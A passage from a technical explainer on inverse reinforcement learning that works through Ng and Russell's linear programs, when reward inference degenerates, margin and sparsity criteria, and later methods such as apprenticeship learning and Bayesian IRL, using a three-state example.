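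They distinguish three regimes: the origin may be inside the hull, on its boundary or outside it. If it is inside, they conclude that no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a reward of 1 in every state always does. The explanation is that the entries of each point add up to zero, so the points never fill n-dimensional space. They lie in a flat subspace with one dimension fewer, and the hull has an inside only within that subspace. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, themselves use the fact that differences between rows of transition probabilities lie in this subspace. If we apply the test there, "no nonzero reward" becomes "no reward except the constants". (If there are other empty rewards, such as the one for sunshine, the points lie in a smaller subspace still, and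 the test belongs in that one.)

With three states the subspace is a plane, and small changes to the running example produce all three regimes.

| Demonstrator's moves | Alternative moves | What the values must satisfy | Origin | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→3 | 1→3, 2→1, 3→1 | v(2) ≥ v(3) ≥ v(1) | Outside the hull | The wedge described above |
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→3 | 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 | v(2) = v(3) ≥ v(1) | On the boundary | r(2) = r(3) ≥ r(1) |
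| 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 | v(1) = v(2) = v(3) | Inside the hull | Constants only |

The top row shows the original world. The line segment between its two distinct points, (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −0.9, 1.9), does not pass through the origin, so some rewards make the demonstrator's policy uniquely optimal.

In the middle row, the alternative action in state 3 leads to state 2 instead of state 1. In state 1 the demonstrator picks state 2 over state 3, and in state 3 it picks state 3 over state 2. Both choices can be optimal only if states 2 and 3 have equal value. The reward (0, 1, 1) still fits and is still informative about the demonstrator, since it makes state 1 worth less than the others. But every reward that fits produces ties in states 1 and 3, so none makes the policy uniquely optimal.

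In the bottom row, the demonstrator keeps circling in one direction although it could go the other way. Its choices imply v(2) ≥ v(3), v(3) ≥ v(1) and v(1) ≥ v(2), so all three values are equal and the reward must be constant. These comparisons form a cycle like the one in Afriat's problem, except that here they may all be ties. A different algorithm would not help, because no informative reward of this type exists.

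Zhu and colleagues expect a similar failure in behavioural experiments where an animal must complete several subgoals in turn. The animal's actions may make sense for each subgoal but conflict if the observer attributes them all to one fixed reward, and the calculation is then likely to return zero.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the observer to know the demonstrator's action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the feasible reward set by the demonstrator's occupancy measure from a given starting distribution, so the behaviour must be optimal only from that distribution. If the demonstrator in the three-state world starts in state 3, it stays there. An observer can then conclude that 1.9 × r(3) ≥ r(1) + 0.9 × r(2) and that r(3) ≥ r(1), but not that r(2) ≥ r(3), because that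 inequality depended on the choice in state 1. The reward (0, 0, 1), which the full policy rules out, is therefore feasible.

The theorem also assumes a deterministic policy, though this is easy to relax. An optimal agent randomizes only between equally good actions, so each action it sometimes takes gives an equation instead of an inequality. For example, if the demonstrator in state 1 sometimes went to state 2 and sometimes to state 3, then r(2) = r(3).

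Exact optimality is a much more serious assumption. Suppose the true reward is (0, 1, 1), but the demonstrator takes the alternative action in state 3 by mistake and the observer records it as the policy there. The observer now believes that the demonstrator goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, and could have stayed in state 3. The new inequalities require v(1) = v(3) and v(2) ≥ v(3). The rewards that satisfy them are the constants plus any positive multiple of (0, 1.9, 0.9), so with r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, r(3) must be about 0.474. A single mistake excludes the true reward and narrows a range of answers to one number. The observer could not detect the mistake from the calculation, and might well take the narrower answer for a better one.

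The observer must also know the transition probabilities, including those for actions the demonstrator never takes. In the first two rows of the table of regimes, the demonstrator makes the same moves, and the only difference is where an unused action would have led. That difference determines whether r(3) can be lower than r(2). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves for a broad class of behavioural models that an observer with the wrong transition probabilities can infer a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* finds that this class of models is not robust to even arbitrarily small errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

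### Rewards that depend on the action

The last assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Zhu and colleagues adopt it for simplicity and note that the reward can readily depend on the action too. Let r_a be the vector of rewards for taking action a in each state. The demonstrator's values are then v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r_a₁, and its policy is optimal if and only if

v ≥ r_a + γP_a v for every other action a.

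The immediate rewards no longer cancel, because they may differ between the two actions. The inequalities are still linear, but they now have nk unknown rewards instead of n.

All the solutions are easy to write down. Choose any values v whatsoever, and any margins m_a that aren't negative, one for each state and each other action. Then set

r_a₁ = v − γPv

r_a = v − γP_a v − m_a.

Under this reward, the demonstrator's policy has the values v, and each alternative falls short by exactly the chosen margin. In the three-state world, the six unknown rewards correspond to three values and three margins, and the observer can choose all six freely. But with state-only rewards, the margins in states 2 and 3 had to be equal. Potential shaping describes the freedom to choose v.

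It follows that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some reward on actions. Setting v to zero and all the margins to 1 gives a reward of 0 for doing what the demonstrator does and −1 for anything else. This reward accounts for the demonstrator that walks in circles, for which no informative state reward exists, by penalizing each step in the wrong direction. Unlike a constant reward, it singles out the demonstrator's policy, but it only restates the observed actions, so the observer learns nothing from it about why the demonstrator prefers that direction.

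Kim and colleagues describe the feasible set for such rewards geometrically. Each policy has an occupancy measure over state–action pairs, and together these measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Up to a fixed scale, a policy's total reward is the sum of each pair's reward times its occupancy. A reward is therefore a direction in space, and the optimal policies are those whose occupancy measures lie furthest in that direction. If d_e is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the feasible rewards are those with

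r · (d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every d in the polytope.

Mathematicians call this set the normal cone at d_e. A sharp corner of the polytope is the furthest point in many directions, so the cone there is wide. In the middle of a face, only directions perpendicular to the face qualify.

Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be nonnegative and to add up to 1. This fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward. However, a reward that is the same for every state–action pair still satisfies all the constraints, so a linear programming solver given no further criteria may return it.

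## Choosing one reward by linear programming

An observer who wants to predict or reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour has to choose one reward. Ng and Russell added a criterion for the linear programming solver to maximise so that it would not return a degenerate reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives one algorithm for a finite world where the observer knows the full policy, a second for a world with too many states to list, and a third for an observer who has only recordings of some runs.

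### Large margins and small rewards

The first algorithm chooses a reward using two criteria. The demonstrator's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, summed over all states, and rewards should be small, with zeros in most states if possible. The algorithm measures the size of the rewards by their L1 norm, ‖r‖₁, the sum of their absolute values. A weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the second criterion counts against the first.

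Let d(i, a) be entry i of (P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ r. This is the margin over action a in state i divided by γ, and since the division only changes the scale of λ, the calculations below call d(i, a) the margin. The program is then to maximise

(the sum over states i of the smallest d(i, a)) − λ‖r‖₁

subject to d(i, a) ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a, and −R_max ≤ r(i) ≤ R_max for every state.

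If we removed the bound R_max, we could increase any positive score without limit by scaling up the reward, because the feasible set is a cone. As Zhu and colleagues note, the size of the bound affects how large the nonzero rewards are but not which ones are nonzero.

Minimums and absolute values are not linear, but the standard method replaces them with extra unknowns and linear inequalities. For each state, we add an unknown t(i) with t(i) ≤ d(i, a) for every other action a, and an unknown u(i) with u(i) ≥ r(i) and u(i) ≥ −r(i). We then maximise the sum of the t(i) minus λ times the sum of the u(i). The solver therefore raises each t(i) to the smallest margin and lowers each u(i) to the absolute value of r(i). This is a linear program with three unknowns per state. A 16 by 16 grid with five actions gives 768 unknowns and about 3,000 inequalities, which is a small problem for a modern solver.

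Parr's (2024) Brown University lecture, *Learning From Observing Behavior*, presents a variant that adds up the margins over all the other actions instead of using only the margin over the next-best one. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two actions. With more actions, a reward can score highly under the variant by making a terrible action even worse, even if the demonstrator's action is barely better than the next-best one.

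### The solution for three states

In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, the margin is r(2) − r(3) in state 1 and 1.9 × r(3) − r(1) − 0.9 × r(2) in each of the other two states. Adding the three gives

−2 × r(1) − 0.8 × r(2) + 2.8 × r(3).

With R_max = 1, we want r(1) as low as possible and r(3) as high as possible. Lowering r(2) would also increase the sum, but r(2) can't go below r(3), so the two end up equal. If both are t, with t between 0 and 1, and r(1) is −1, the score is 2 + 2t − λ(1 + 2t). Increasing t therefore raises the score only if λ is less than 1.

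| λ | Reward returned | Margins in states 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | 0, 2, 2 | 4 − 3λ |
| Between 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 2 − λ |
| Above 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The two nonzero answers describe the same preferences. Adding 1 to every entry gives (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 1), which differ only in scale, and the second is the reward from the start of the example. The program recovered that reward partly by luck, because if the true reward had been (0, 1, 0.6), the demonstrator would have acted the same way and the program would have returned the same answers.

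Both answers also leave a tie in state 1, so an agent that maximises the recovered reward may go straight to state 3. Under (0, 1, 0.6), that shortcut would lower its return by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes Ng and Russell's inequalities as a condition for the policy to be uniquely optimal, but the program imposes only the weak inequalities, which allow ties.

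The tie arises because the program maximises the sum of the margins. Starting from (−1, 1, 1), lowering r(3) by 0.1 would raise the margin in state 1 by 0.1, but it would lower the other two by 0.19 each. A program that maximised the smallest margin would return about (−1, 1, 0.31), which gives all three states a margin of 0.69 and makes the demonstrator's policy uniquely optimal. (Komanduru and Honorio later required every margin to reach a fixed size, as support vector machines do.)

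The sum also depends on how many states of each kind the model has, so the program's answer can change even when we learn nothing new about what the demonstrator does in the original states. Suppose we add three states that no action ever enters, and in which the actions have the same effects as in state 1. The sum then counts the margin r(2) − r(3) four times. With λ = 0, the best rewards for the original three states become about (−1, 1, −0.05), and the tie moves from state 1 to states 2 and 3.

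### Setting the penalty

As λ increases, the answer eventually jumps to zero, at a threshold λ₀. A nonzero reward scores higher than the zero reward only if its total margin is greater than λ‖r‖₁, so λ₀ is the largest ratio of total margin to norm of any feasible reward. In the three-state world, the ratio is 4/3 for (−1, 1, 1), 1 for (0, 1, 1) and 2 for (−1, 0, 0). No feasible reward has a ratio above 2, so λ₀ = 2.

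Fischer suggests setting λ just below the threshold, which should give the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere. In the example, that reward is (−1, 0, 0), which has a single nonzero entry.

Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the threshold. It takes the rate at which the total margin changes as each entry of the reward moves away from zero, and picks the largest. If several actions tie for next best, there is more than one set of rates, and they use the set whose largest rate is smallest. The rates in the three-state world are −2, −0.8 and 2.8, so the formula gives 2.8 instead of 2. They correctly prove that the zero reward is optimal for any λ above this value. But the formula leaves out the requirement that the demonstrator's policy be optimal, so it can overestimate the threshold. The ratio of 2.8 belongs to the reward (0, 0, 1), which the demonstrator's choice in state 1 rules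 out.

This hardly matters in practice because Zhu and colleagues recommend finding λ by bisection. The computer solves the program for the λ at the midpoint of an interval, checks whether the score is zero, and keeps the half of the interval that contains the threshold. Bisection finds the true threshold because it uses all the inequalities.

The code they supply for this search also requires every reward to be nonnegative, unlike their main program. In the three-state world, this changes the answer to (0, 1, 1) for λ below 1 and to zero for λ above 1. The preferences are the same as before, but the threshold is half as high. A value of λ that gives a nonzero reward in one version may therefore give zero in the other.

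### Features for large state spaces

A table of rewards is impractical if the state consists of continuous quantities, such as a car's position and speed. The second algorithm instead writes the reward as a weighted sum of known functions of the state, called features:

r(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s).

The observer chooses the features φ, and the linear program finds the weights α. Values are linear in the reward, so we can compute the demonstrator's value function once for each feature, as if that feature were the whole reward, and then add the results, weighted by α. The number of unknowns depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

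Each inequality requires the demonstrator's action in a given state to lead to at least as high an expected value at the next step as one alternative action does. Every combination of state and alternative action has its own inequality, so a continuous state space has infinitely many. Ng and Russell therefore imposed the inequalities only on a large, finite sample of states. A reward that satisfies them in all the sampled states could still violate them elsewhere.

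A second difficulty is that the chosen features may not be able to express any informative reward that makes the policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations but penalized them. A margin x adds x to the score if it is positive and 2x if it is negative. The problem is still a linear program because the contribution is always the smaller of x and 2x. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1.

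For example, suppose the only feature in the three-state world is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. The possible rewards are then α(0, 0, 1), with margins of −α in state 1 and 1.9α in states 2 and 3, so only α = 0 satisfies all the inequalities. With the doubled penalty, a positive α scores −2α + 3.8α = 1.8α, so the program returns α = 1 and the reward (0, 0, 1). This reward violates the inequality in state 1 but satisfies those in states 2 and 3, so it is probably more useful than a reward of zero.

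Fischer notes that Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically. In this example, any factor below 3.8 gives (0, 0, 1), and any factor above 3.8 gives zero.

### Recordings instead of a policy

The third algorithm is for an observer who has only a finite set of trajectories, which record the states the demonstrator passed through. The observer cannot write down the inequalities for each state, because they require the whole policy. Instead, the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy yields more reward than other policies, given a fixed distribution of starting states.

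The observer adds up each feature's discounted values along every recorded trajectory, then averages the totals over all trajectories. With γ = 0.9, the first 50 steps account for more than 99% of the discount weight, so recordings can be fairly short. The demonstrator's estimated return under any weights α is the weighted sum of these averages. The observer must also be able to simulate other policies to estimate their feature averages, and to compute an optimal policy for any proposed reward.

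The Gradient describes the procedure as a loop that begins with one randomly generated policy:

1. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise the demonstrator's total advantage over all the policies found so far. As before, a negative advantage counts double.
2. Compute an optimal policy for the resulting reward.
3. Add that policy to the list and repeat, until the reward is satisfactory or a set number of rounds has passed.

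Step 2 looks for a policy that earns more than the demonstrator under the current reward. If the demonstrator is not optimal under that reward, such a policy exists, and it is used in the next round to choose a new reward.

This example runs the loop in the three-state world, with one feature per state, exact averages, and a demonstrator that starts in state 1. Suppose the first random policy alternates between states 1 and 2.

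| Round | Policies on the list | Weights found | Best policy under those weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back and forth | (−1, −1, 1) | Shortcut to state 3, then stay |
| 2 | Back and forth, shortcut | (−1, −1, 1) | The shortcut again |
| 3 | Back and forth, shortcut twice | (−1, −1, 1) | The shortcut again |
| 4 | Back and forth, shortcut three times | (−1, 1, 1) | The demonstrator's policy, tied with the shortcut |

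Under (−1, −1, 1), the demonstrator beats the back-and-forth policy by 16.2 but loses to the shortcut by 1.8, which lowers the score by 3.6 after doubling. Under (−1, 1, 1), the demonstrator beats the back-and-forth policy by about 8.5 and ties with the shortcut. The first reward has the higher score until the shortcut is on the list three times, when the first reward's score falls to 16.2 − 10.8 = 5.4.

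The loop reaches a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal only because the list counts repeated policies. If the list kept one copy of each, the weights would stay at (−1, −1, 1) forever, even though the observer already has a policy that scores higher than the demonstrator's under that reward. Parr calls the algorithm not very practical or efficient but an important first step. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) replaced it with a loop that provably stops after a small number of rounds.

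### The experiments of 2000

Ng and Russell tested their methods on three small problems where they knew the true reward. Shaz-5 repeats these tests and describes their designs in the code repository *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

The first was a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner, and the run ends when it reaches the upper right corner. It chooses one of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The policy and the transition probabilities give the observer 75 inequalities on 25 unknown rewards. In the repeat, Shaz-5 recovered a reward that was close to the true one. The Gradient reproduces Ng and Russell's plots, in which the estimated reward gets simpler as λ increases.

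The true reward on this grid is nonzero in just one state, and the L1 penalty is designed to find such sparse rewards. The test shows that the program can recover a sparse reward from a perfect policy, but it is not evidence that the penalty would help if the true reward were spread over many states.

The second problem was the mountain car, a standard test in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. The run stops there, so the car does better by arriving sooner. If the run never ended, giving the same reward at every step would be degenerate.

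This test of the second algorithm used 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped features that depend on position but not velocity. According to the slides *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, Ng and Russell divided the state space into 120 by 120 cells and used 5,000 states in the linear program. With the usual three actions (accelerate left, accelerate right or coast), this gives 10,000 comparisons to determine 26 weights. Shaz-5 reports that the reward found by the algorithm captures the structure of the true one. Restricting the features to position made the problem easier by building in the fact that the true reward does not depend on velocity, which an observer wouldn't normally know.

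In the third problem, Ng and Russell applied the trajectory algorithm to a continuous version of the grid. The state is a point in a 1-by-1 square, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the small square where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Entering the small square doesn't end the run, so the agent should stay there if it can. The features were two-dimensional bell curves. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable.

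In all three problems, the demonstrator was a policy computed for a reward the experimenters had written, so the results don't show whether the rules pick out the right reward for a person or an animal.

### A convex program for behavioural scientists

Zhu and colleagues returned to the first algorithm, the Ng–Russell program, 25 years later because it is convex. In a convex program, any local optimum, meaning a solution better than its neighbours, is also the best solution overall. Most later methods search for a reward step by step and may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Zhu and colleagues argue that convexity matters in psychology and neuroscience, where others need to be able to reproduce an estimated reward.

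Convexity guarantees a single best score, but several rewards can achieve it. In the three-state world with λ exactly 1, every reward of the form (−1, t, t) with t between 0 and 1 achieves the best score, so two solvers could return different rewards.

Ng and Russell did not explain how to implement the solver. Zhu and colleagues wrote the linear program in CVXPY, a Python library that lets users type an objective and constraints much as they appear on paper. Their code is about thirty lines long and takes the transition matrices, γ, λ and R_max as inputs.

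They tested it on the 16 by 16 grid with λ = 2 and R_max = 100. The program took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. Zhu and colleagues say that other methods generally need minutes for a problem of this size, although they give no side-by-side timings. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of states, and the cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

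The program requires the observed policy to be optimal, so the mismatch in 6% of the 256 states, or about 15 of them, must come from ties, apart from any rounding error in the solver. In those states the observed action is one of several best actions under the recovered reward, and the policy computed from that reward takes another. The same happens in state 1 of the small example.

The cosine similarity is harder to interpret because it changes when we add a constant to every reward. For example, the equivalent rewards (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. The share of matching actions is a better measure, at least for this grid.

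### Demonstrators with several subgoals

Zhu and colleagues also adapted the program to a demonstrator that pursues one subgoal after another. In that case, a single fixed reward may have to be zero. They split the recording wherever the subgoal changes and solve a separate program for each segment, using only the states visited in that segment, which makes the transition matrices smaller. If an action could lead outside those states, they rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If an action leads only outside, they treat it as staying in the current state.

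They tested this on a 48 by 48 grid where a "greedy snake" chases one rewarded cell at a time. When the snake reaches the cell, the reward moves to a random place. The recording had 2,022 actions and 48 changes of reward location. In each segment, the cell with the highest estimated reward was the correct one, and the estimated rewards predicted 94% of the snake's actions. Processing all the segments took 432 milliseconds.

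This is a fairly easy test, because Zhu and colleagues gave the program the times at which the reward moved. Each segment ends when the snake reaches its target, so an observer could have found the target from the segment's last cell. The predictions of individual actions are more informative. In a real experiment, the researcher would first have to estimate when the subgoals changed, and Zhu and colleagues point to existing methods for this.

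### A shorter horizon than the demonstrator's

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested an adapted version of the linear program with varying amounts of data. Two of their four tasks were grids of 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 cells with a few rewarded goals. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects. They generated ten worlds for each task and counted the states where the policy computed from the recovered reward differed from the expert's.

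The expert's discount factor was 0.99, but the program matched the expert best with a smaller one, regardless of the amount of data. An observer who doesn't have the full policy can find a good value by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues fitted a reward to 80% of the recorded state–action pairs with each of 20 discount factors, then kept the discount factor whose reward best predicted the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing the discount factor with knowledge of the expert's action in every state.

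Xu and colleagues' explanation is that fewer policies can be optimal when the discount factor is small, so the program is less able to fit chance features of the data. That can't be right if the observer may choose any reward on state–action pairs, because penalising every departure from the demonstrator's actions makes those actions optimal at every discount factor, including zero. Their experiments are more convincing, but they measured how well actions matched the demonstrator's, not whether the recovered reward was the true one. The wrong discount factor might well improve the match while making the recovered reward less accurate.

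### What justifies the two rules

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls its rules for choosing a reward "natural heuristics", and The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell expected there might be other useful ones. Mittal (2023) summarizes the paper and lists questions it left open, including how to handle noisy or suboptimal actions and when observations can identify the reward.

The demonstrator's actions do not support the margin rule. An optimal agent takes the better action whether it is better by 10 or by 0.01. Someone who always takes the slightly shorter of two routes to work may care very little which one they take. By maximising the margins, the observer assumes that the demonstrator's preferences are strong.

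If every margin is well above zero, small errors in the reward or the transition probabilities won't change which action is best, and an agent that uses the recovered reward will still behave like the demonstrator. This is a practical reason to make the smallest margin large. Maximizing Ng and Russell's sum doesn't ensure this, because the sum can be large while some margins are zero, as in state 1. Even a tiny error may then change the agent's behaviour.

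The sparsity rule is more clearly useful for determining any rewards that don't appear in the inequalities, such as the reward of a state that no action ever enters. With λ = 0, the solver could give such a state any reward within the bounds, but any positive λ makes it zero. A reward with few nonzero entries is also easier for a person to read.

Whether a sparse reward is more likely to be the true one depends on the demonstrator. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how engineers use the same L1 penalty in signal processing to reconstruct a signal from a few measurements. Dong warns that the method assumes sparsity without checking it for the particular source, and that it finds the sparsest solution only under certain conditions. The same caution seems reasonable for rewards, because a driver who cares about speed, comfort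 and distance from other cars has a reward that varies across almost all states.

Sparsity also depends on which level of reward we call zero. The rewards (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) differ only by a constant, so no behaviour could distinguish them, but the first has two nonzero entries and the second has one. Among rewards that differ only by a constant, those with a median of zero have the smallest L1 norm, so the penalty gives the middle-ranking state a reward of zero where the bounds allow it. An observer who reads (−1, 0, 0) as "the agent dislikes state 1" and (0, 1, 1) as "the agent likes states 2 and 3" is mistaking the choice of zero for a difference in the agent's preferences.

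More information about the demonstrator can replace these rules. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) uses recordings of a policy known to be worse than the expert's, and maximises the difference between the two policies' returns. In its experiments, a small number of these recordings were enough to learn an informative reward. Kim and colleagues also maximise the gap to a poor baseline policy, and suggest requiring a positive margin over actions that no demonstrator takes, which would rule out ties directly.

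However, the reward chosen depends on which bad policy is used as the baseline. In the three-state world with rewards between −1 and 1, suppose the demonstrator starts in state 1 and the baseline always takes the alternative action. Maximising the gap while keeping the demonstrator optimal again gives (−1, 1, 1), under which the two routes out of state 1 tie. If the baseline instead takes the shortcut and stays in state 3, the answer is about (−1, 1, −0.05). This reward separates the two routes but makes leaving state 3 as good as staying there.

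Another approach is to average over the feasible rewards instead of picking an extreme one. A linear program always has a solution at a corner of the region defined by its inequalities, where some of the margins are often zero. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* derives a formula, up to scale, for the centroid (average point) of the feasible set. If some reward makes the demonstrator's policy uniquely optimal, an average over the whole set does too. But the observer must first decide how to weight the rewards, and the demonstrator's actions don't determine that either.

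## Demonstrators who are not optimal, 2004 to 2026

One mistake by the demonstrator can make Ng and Russell's inequalities exclude the true reward, as in the earlier three-state world. The rewards that still satisfy the inequalities may all be useless.

Suppose an agent in any of three states can move to either of the other two, and its reward is (0, 1, 1). An optimal agent that starts in state 1 goes to state 2 and then alternates between states 2 and 3, earning a discounted total of 9 when γ = 0.9. Now suppose the demonstrator does the same except that it goes from state 3 to state 1, so it circles from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. This is the circling policy from the discussion of degeneracy, which is optimal only under constant rewards. The two correct actions are still evidence about the reward, but that evidence is lost because the inequalities require all three actions to be optimal.

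Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem with large-margin methods. They say it arises quite often, either because the behaviour is imperfect or because the model leaves out something that the demonstrator responds to. Zhu and colleagues split a recording by subgoal, which handles a reward that changes over time but not mistakes.

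### Matching the demonstrator's behaviour

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem in 2004 by changing the goal to finding a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, whatever that reward is. Their example was driving, which many people do well without being able to say exactly how much speed they would give up for a safer distance from the car in front.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of these features. With one feature per state, they are the occupancy measure. The policy's return is the weighted sum of its feature expectations, so if two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε under every allowed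 reward. The apprentice (the agent that learns from the demonstrator) therefore only has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies:

1. Start the list with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
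3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

This method resembles Ng and Russell's loop for recorded trajectories, but it maximises the demonstrator's smallest advantage instead of the total, so duplicates on the list make no difference. The limit on the vector's length makes step 2 a quadratic program, the same one used to train a support vector machine. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs only a simple projection, and it converged slightly faster in their tests on a 128 by 128 grid.

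In the original three-state world, the demonstrator goes from state 1 to 2 to 3 and stays there. If the list starts with the policy that alternates between states 1 and 2, the first reward is about (−0.43, −0.39, 0.82), and the best policy for it is the shortcut from state 1 to state 3. The second reward is about (−0.72, 0.69, 0.02), and the demonstrator's own policy is optimal for it. In the third round, no weights give the demonstrator any advantage, so the loop stops. Ng and Russell's loop had to add the shortcut three times before it reached this point.

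When the loop stops, some mixture of at most k + 1 of the listed policies has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. The apprentice follows the mixture by picking one policy at random at the start and keeping to it. The list also always includes a policy that earns at most ε less than the demonstrator, and a person can instead look through the list and choose a policy that behaves acceptably.

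Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

If the observer has to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from recordings, 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) recordings are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,900 recordings. This is a worst-case figure. In the three-state world, where nothing is random, one long recording would be enough.

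The guarantee concerns performance, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. In the example, the final reward, shifted and rescaled, is (0, 1, 0.53), although the true reward might be (0, 1, 1). The apprentice may also do no better than the demonstrator. From state 1, the circling demonstrator earns 6.31 of a possible 9, and the apprentice is guaranteed only a return within ε of 6.31.

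### A linear program that can improve on the demonstrator

An apprentice that knows something about the reward in advance can do better than the demonstrator. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known basis rewards, with no negative weights. A policy that beats the demonstrator by some amount on every basis reward therefore beats it by at least that amount on the true reward. They look for the policy whose smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any basis reward is as large as possible.

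The unknowns are a number B and an occupancy measure x, with one entry x(s, a) for each pair of state and action. The program is to maximise B subject to

B ≤ (the return of x under basis reward i) − (the demonstrator's return under basis reward i)

for every i. Further linear constraints ensure that x belongs to an actual policy. The discounted visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that flow in from all states. The solver's answer gives the policy directly, since the probability of action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

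In the world where the demonstrator circles, suppose the apprentice is given that state 1 has zero reward and the other two states have nonnegative rewards, so the basis rewards are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The demonstrator's discounted visits to states 2 and 3 are 3.32 and 2.99. The program returns a policy that goes from state 1 to state 2 about 85% of the time and to state 3 otherwise, then alternates between states 2 and 3. Its discounted visits are 4.67 and 4.33, so it earns about 1.35 more than the demonstrator on each basis reward. Under the true reward (0, 1, 1), this policy earns the maximum of 9.

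Syed and colleagues call the extra gain "a kind of insurance against bad experts". It comes from the ban on negative weights. To avoid assuming anything about the signs of the weights, a user can add the negative of every basis reward to the list. But then any departure from the demonstrator's totals counts as a loss on at least one reward, so the program can at best match the demonstrator.

The linear program ran up to a hundred times faster than an earlier algorithm with the same objective. It also produces a single policy that depends only on the current state, instead of a mixture of policies. It doesn't produce a reward, so a scientist can't use it to learn what an animal is trying to achieve.

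### Probabilities in place of inequalities

To learn a reward from imperfect behaviour, the observer needs some account of how the demonstrator's mistakes arise. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one in 2007 by assuming that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy. For a candidate reward r, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(α × Q(s, a)),

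where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The positive number α expresses confidence in the demonstrator. As α grows, the policy approaches an optimal one, and at α = 0 it is completely random.

In the original three-state world under the reward (0, 1, 1), leaving state 3 is worth 0.9 less than staying. With α = 5, the demonstrator leaves on about 1.1% of its visits, so a recording in which it leaves is about 1/90 as likely as one in which it stays. Such a recording is evidence against this reward but does not exclude it, and correct actions elsewhere can outweigh the mistake.

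The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward, multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward or a set of rewards. The prior can include knowledge about the task. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that makes similar states likely to have similar rewards, since whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

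An apprentice that needs a single reward should use the average over this distribution. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the reward, so a policy's expected return over all the candidate rewards equals its return under their average. An optimal policy for the average reward therefore has the highest expected return. The average has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by taking small random steps through the space of rewards.

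"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, using two demonstrators. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true reward than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward relative to the optimal policy.

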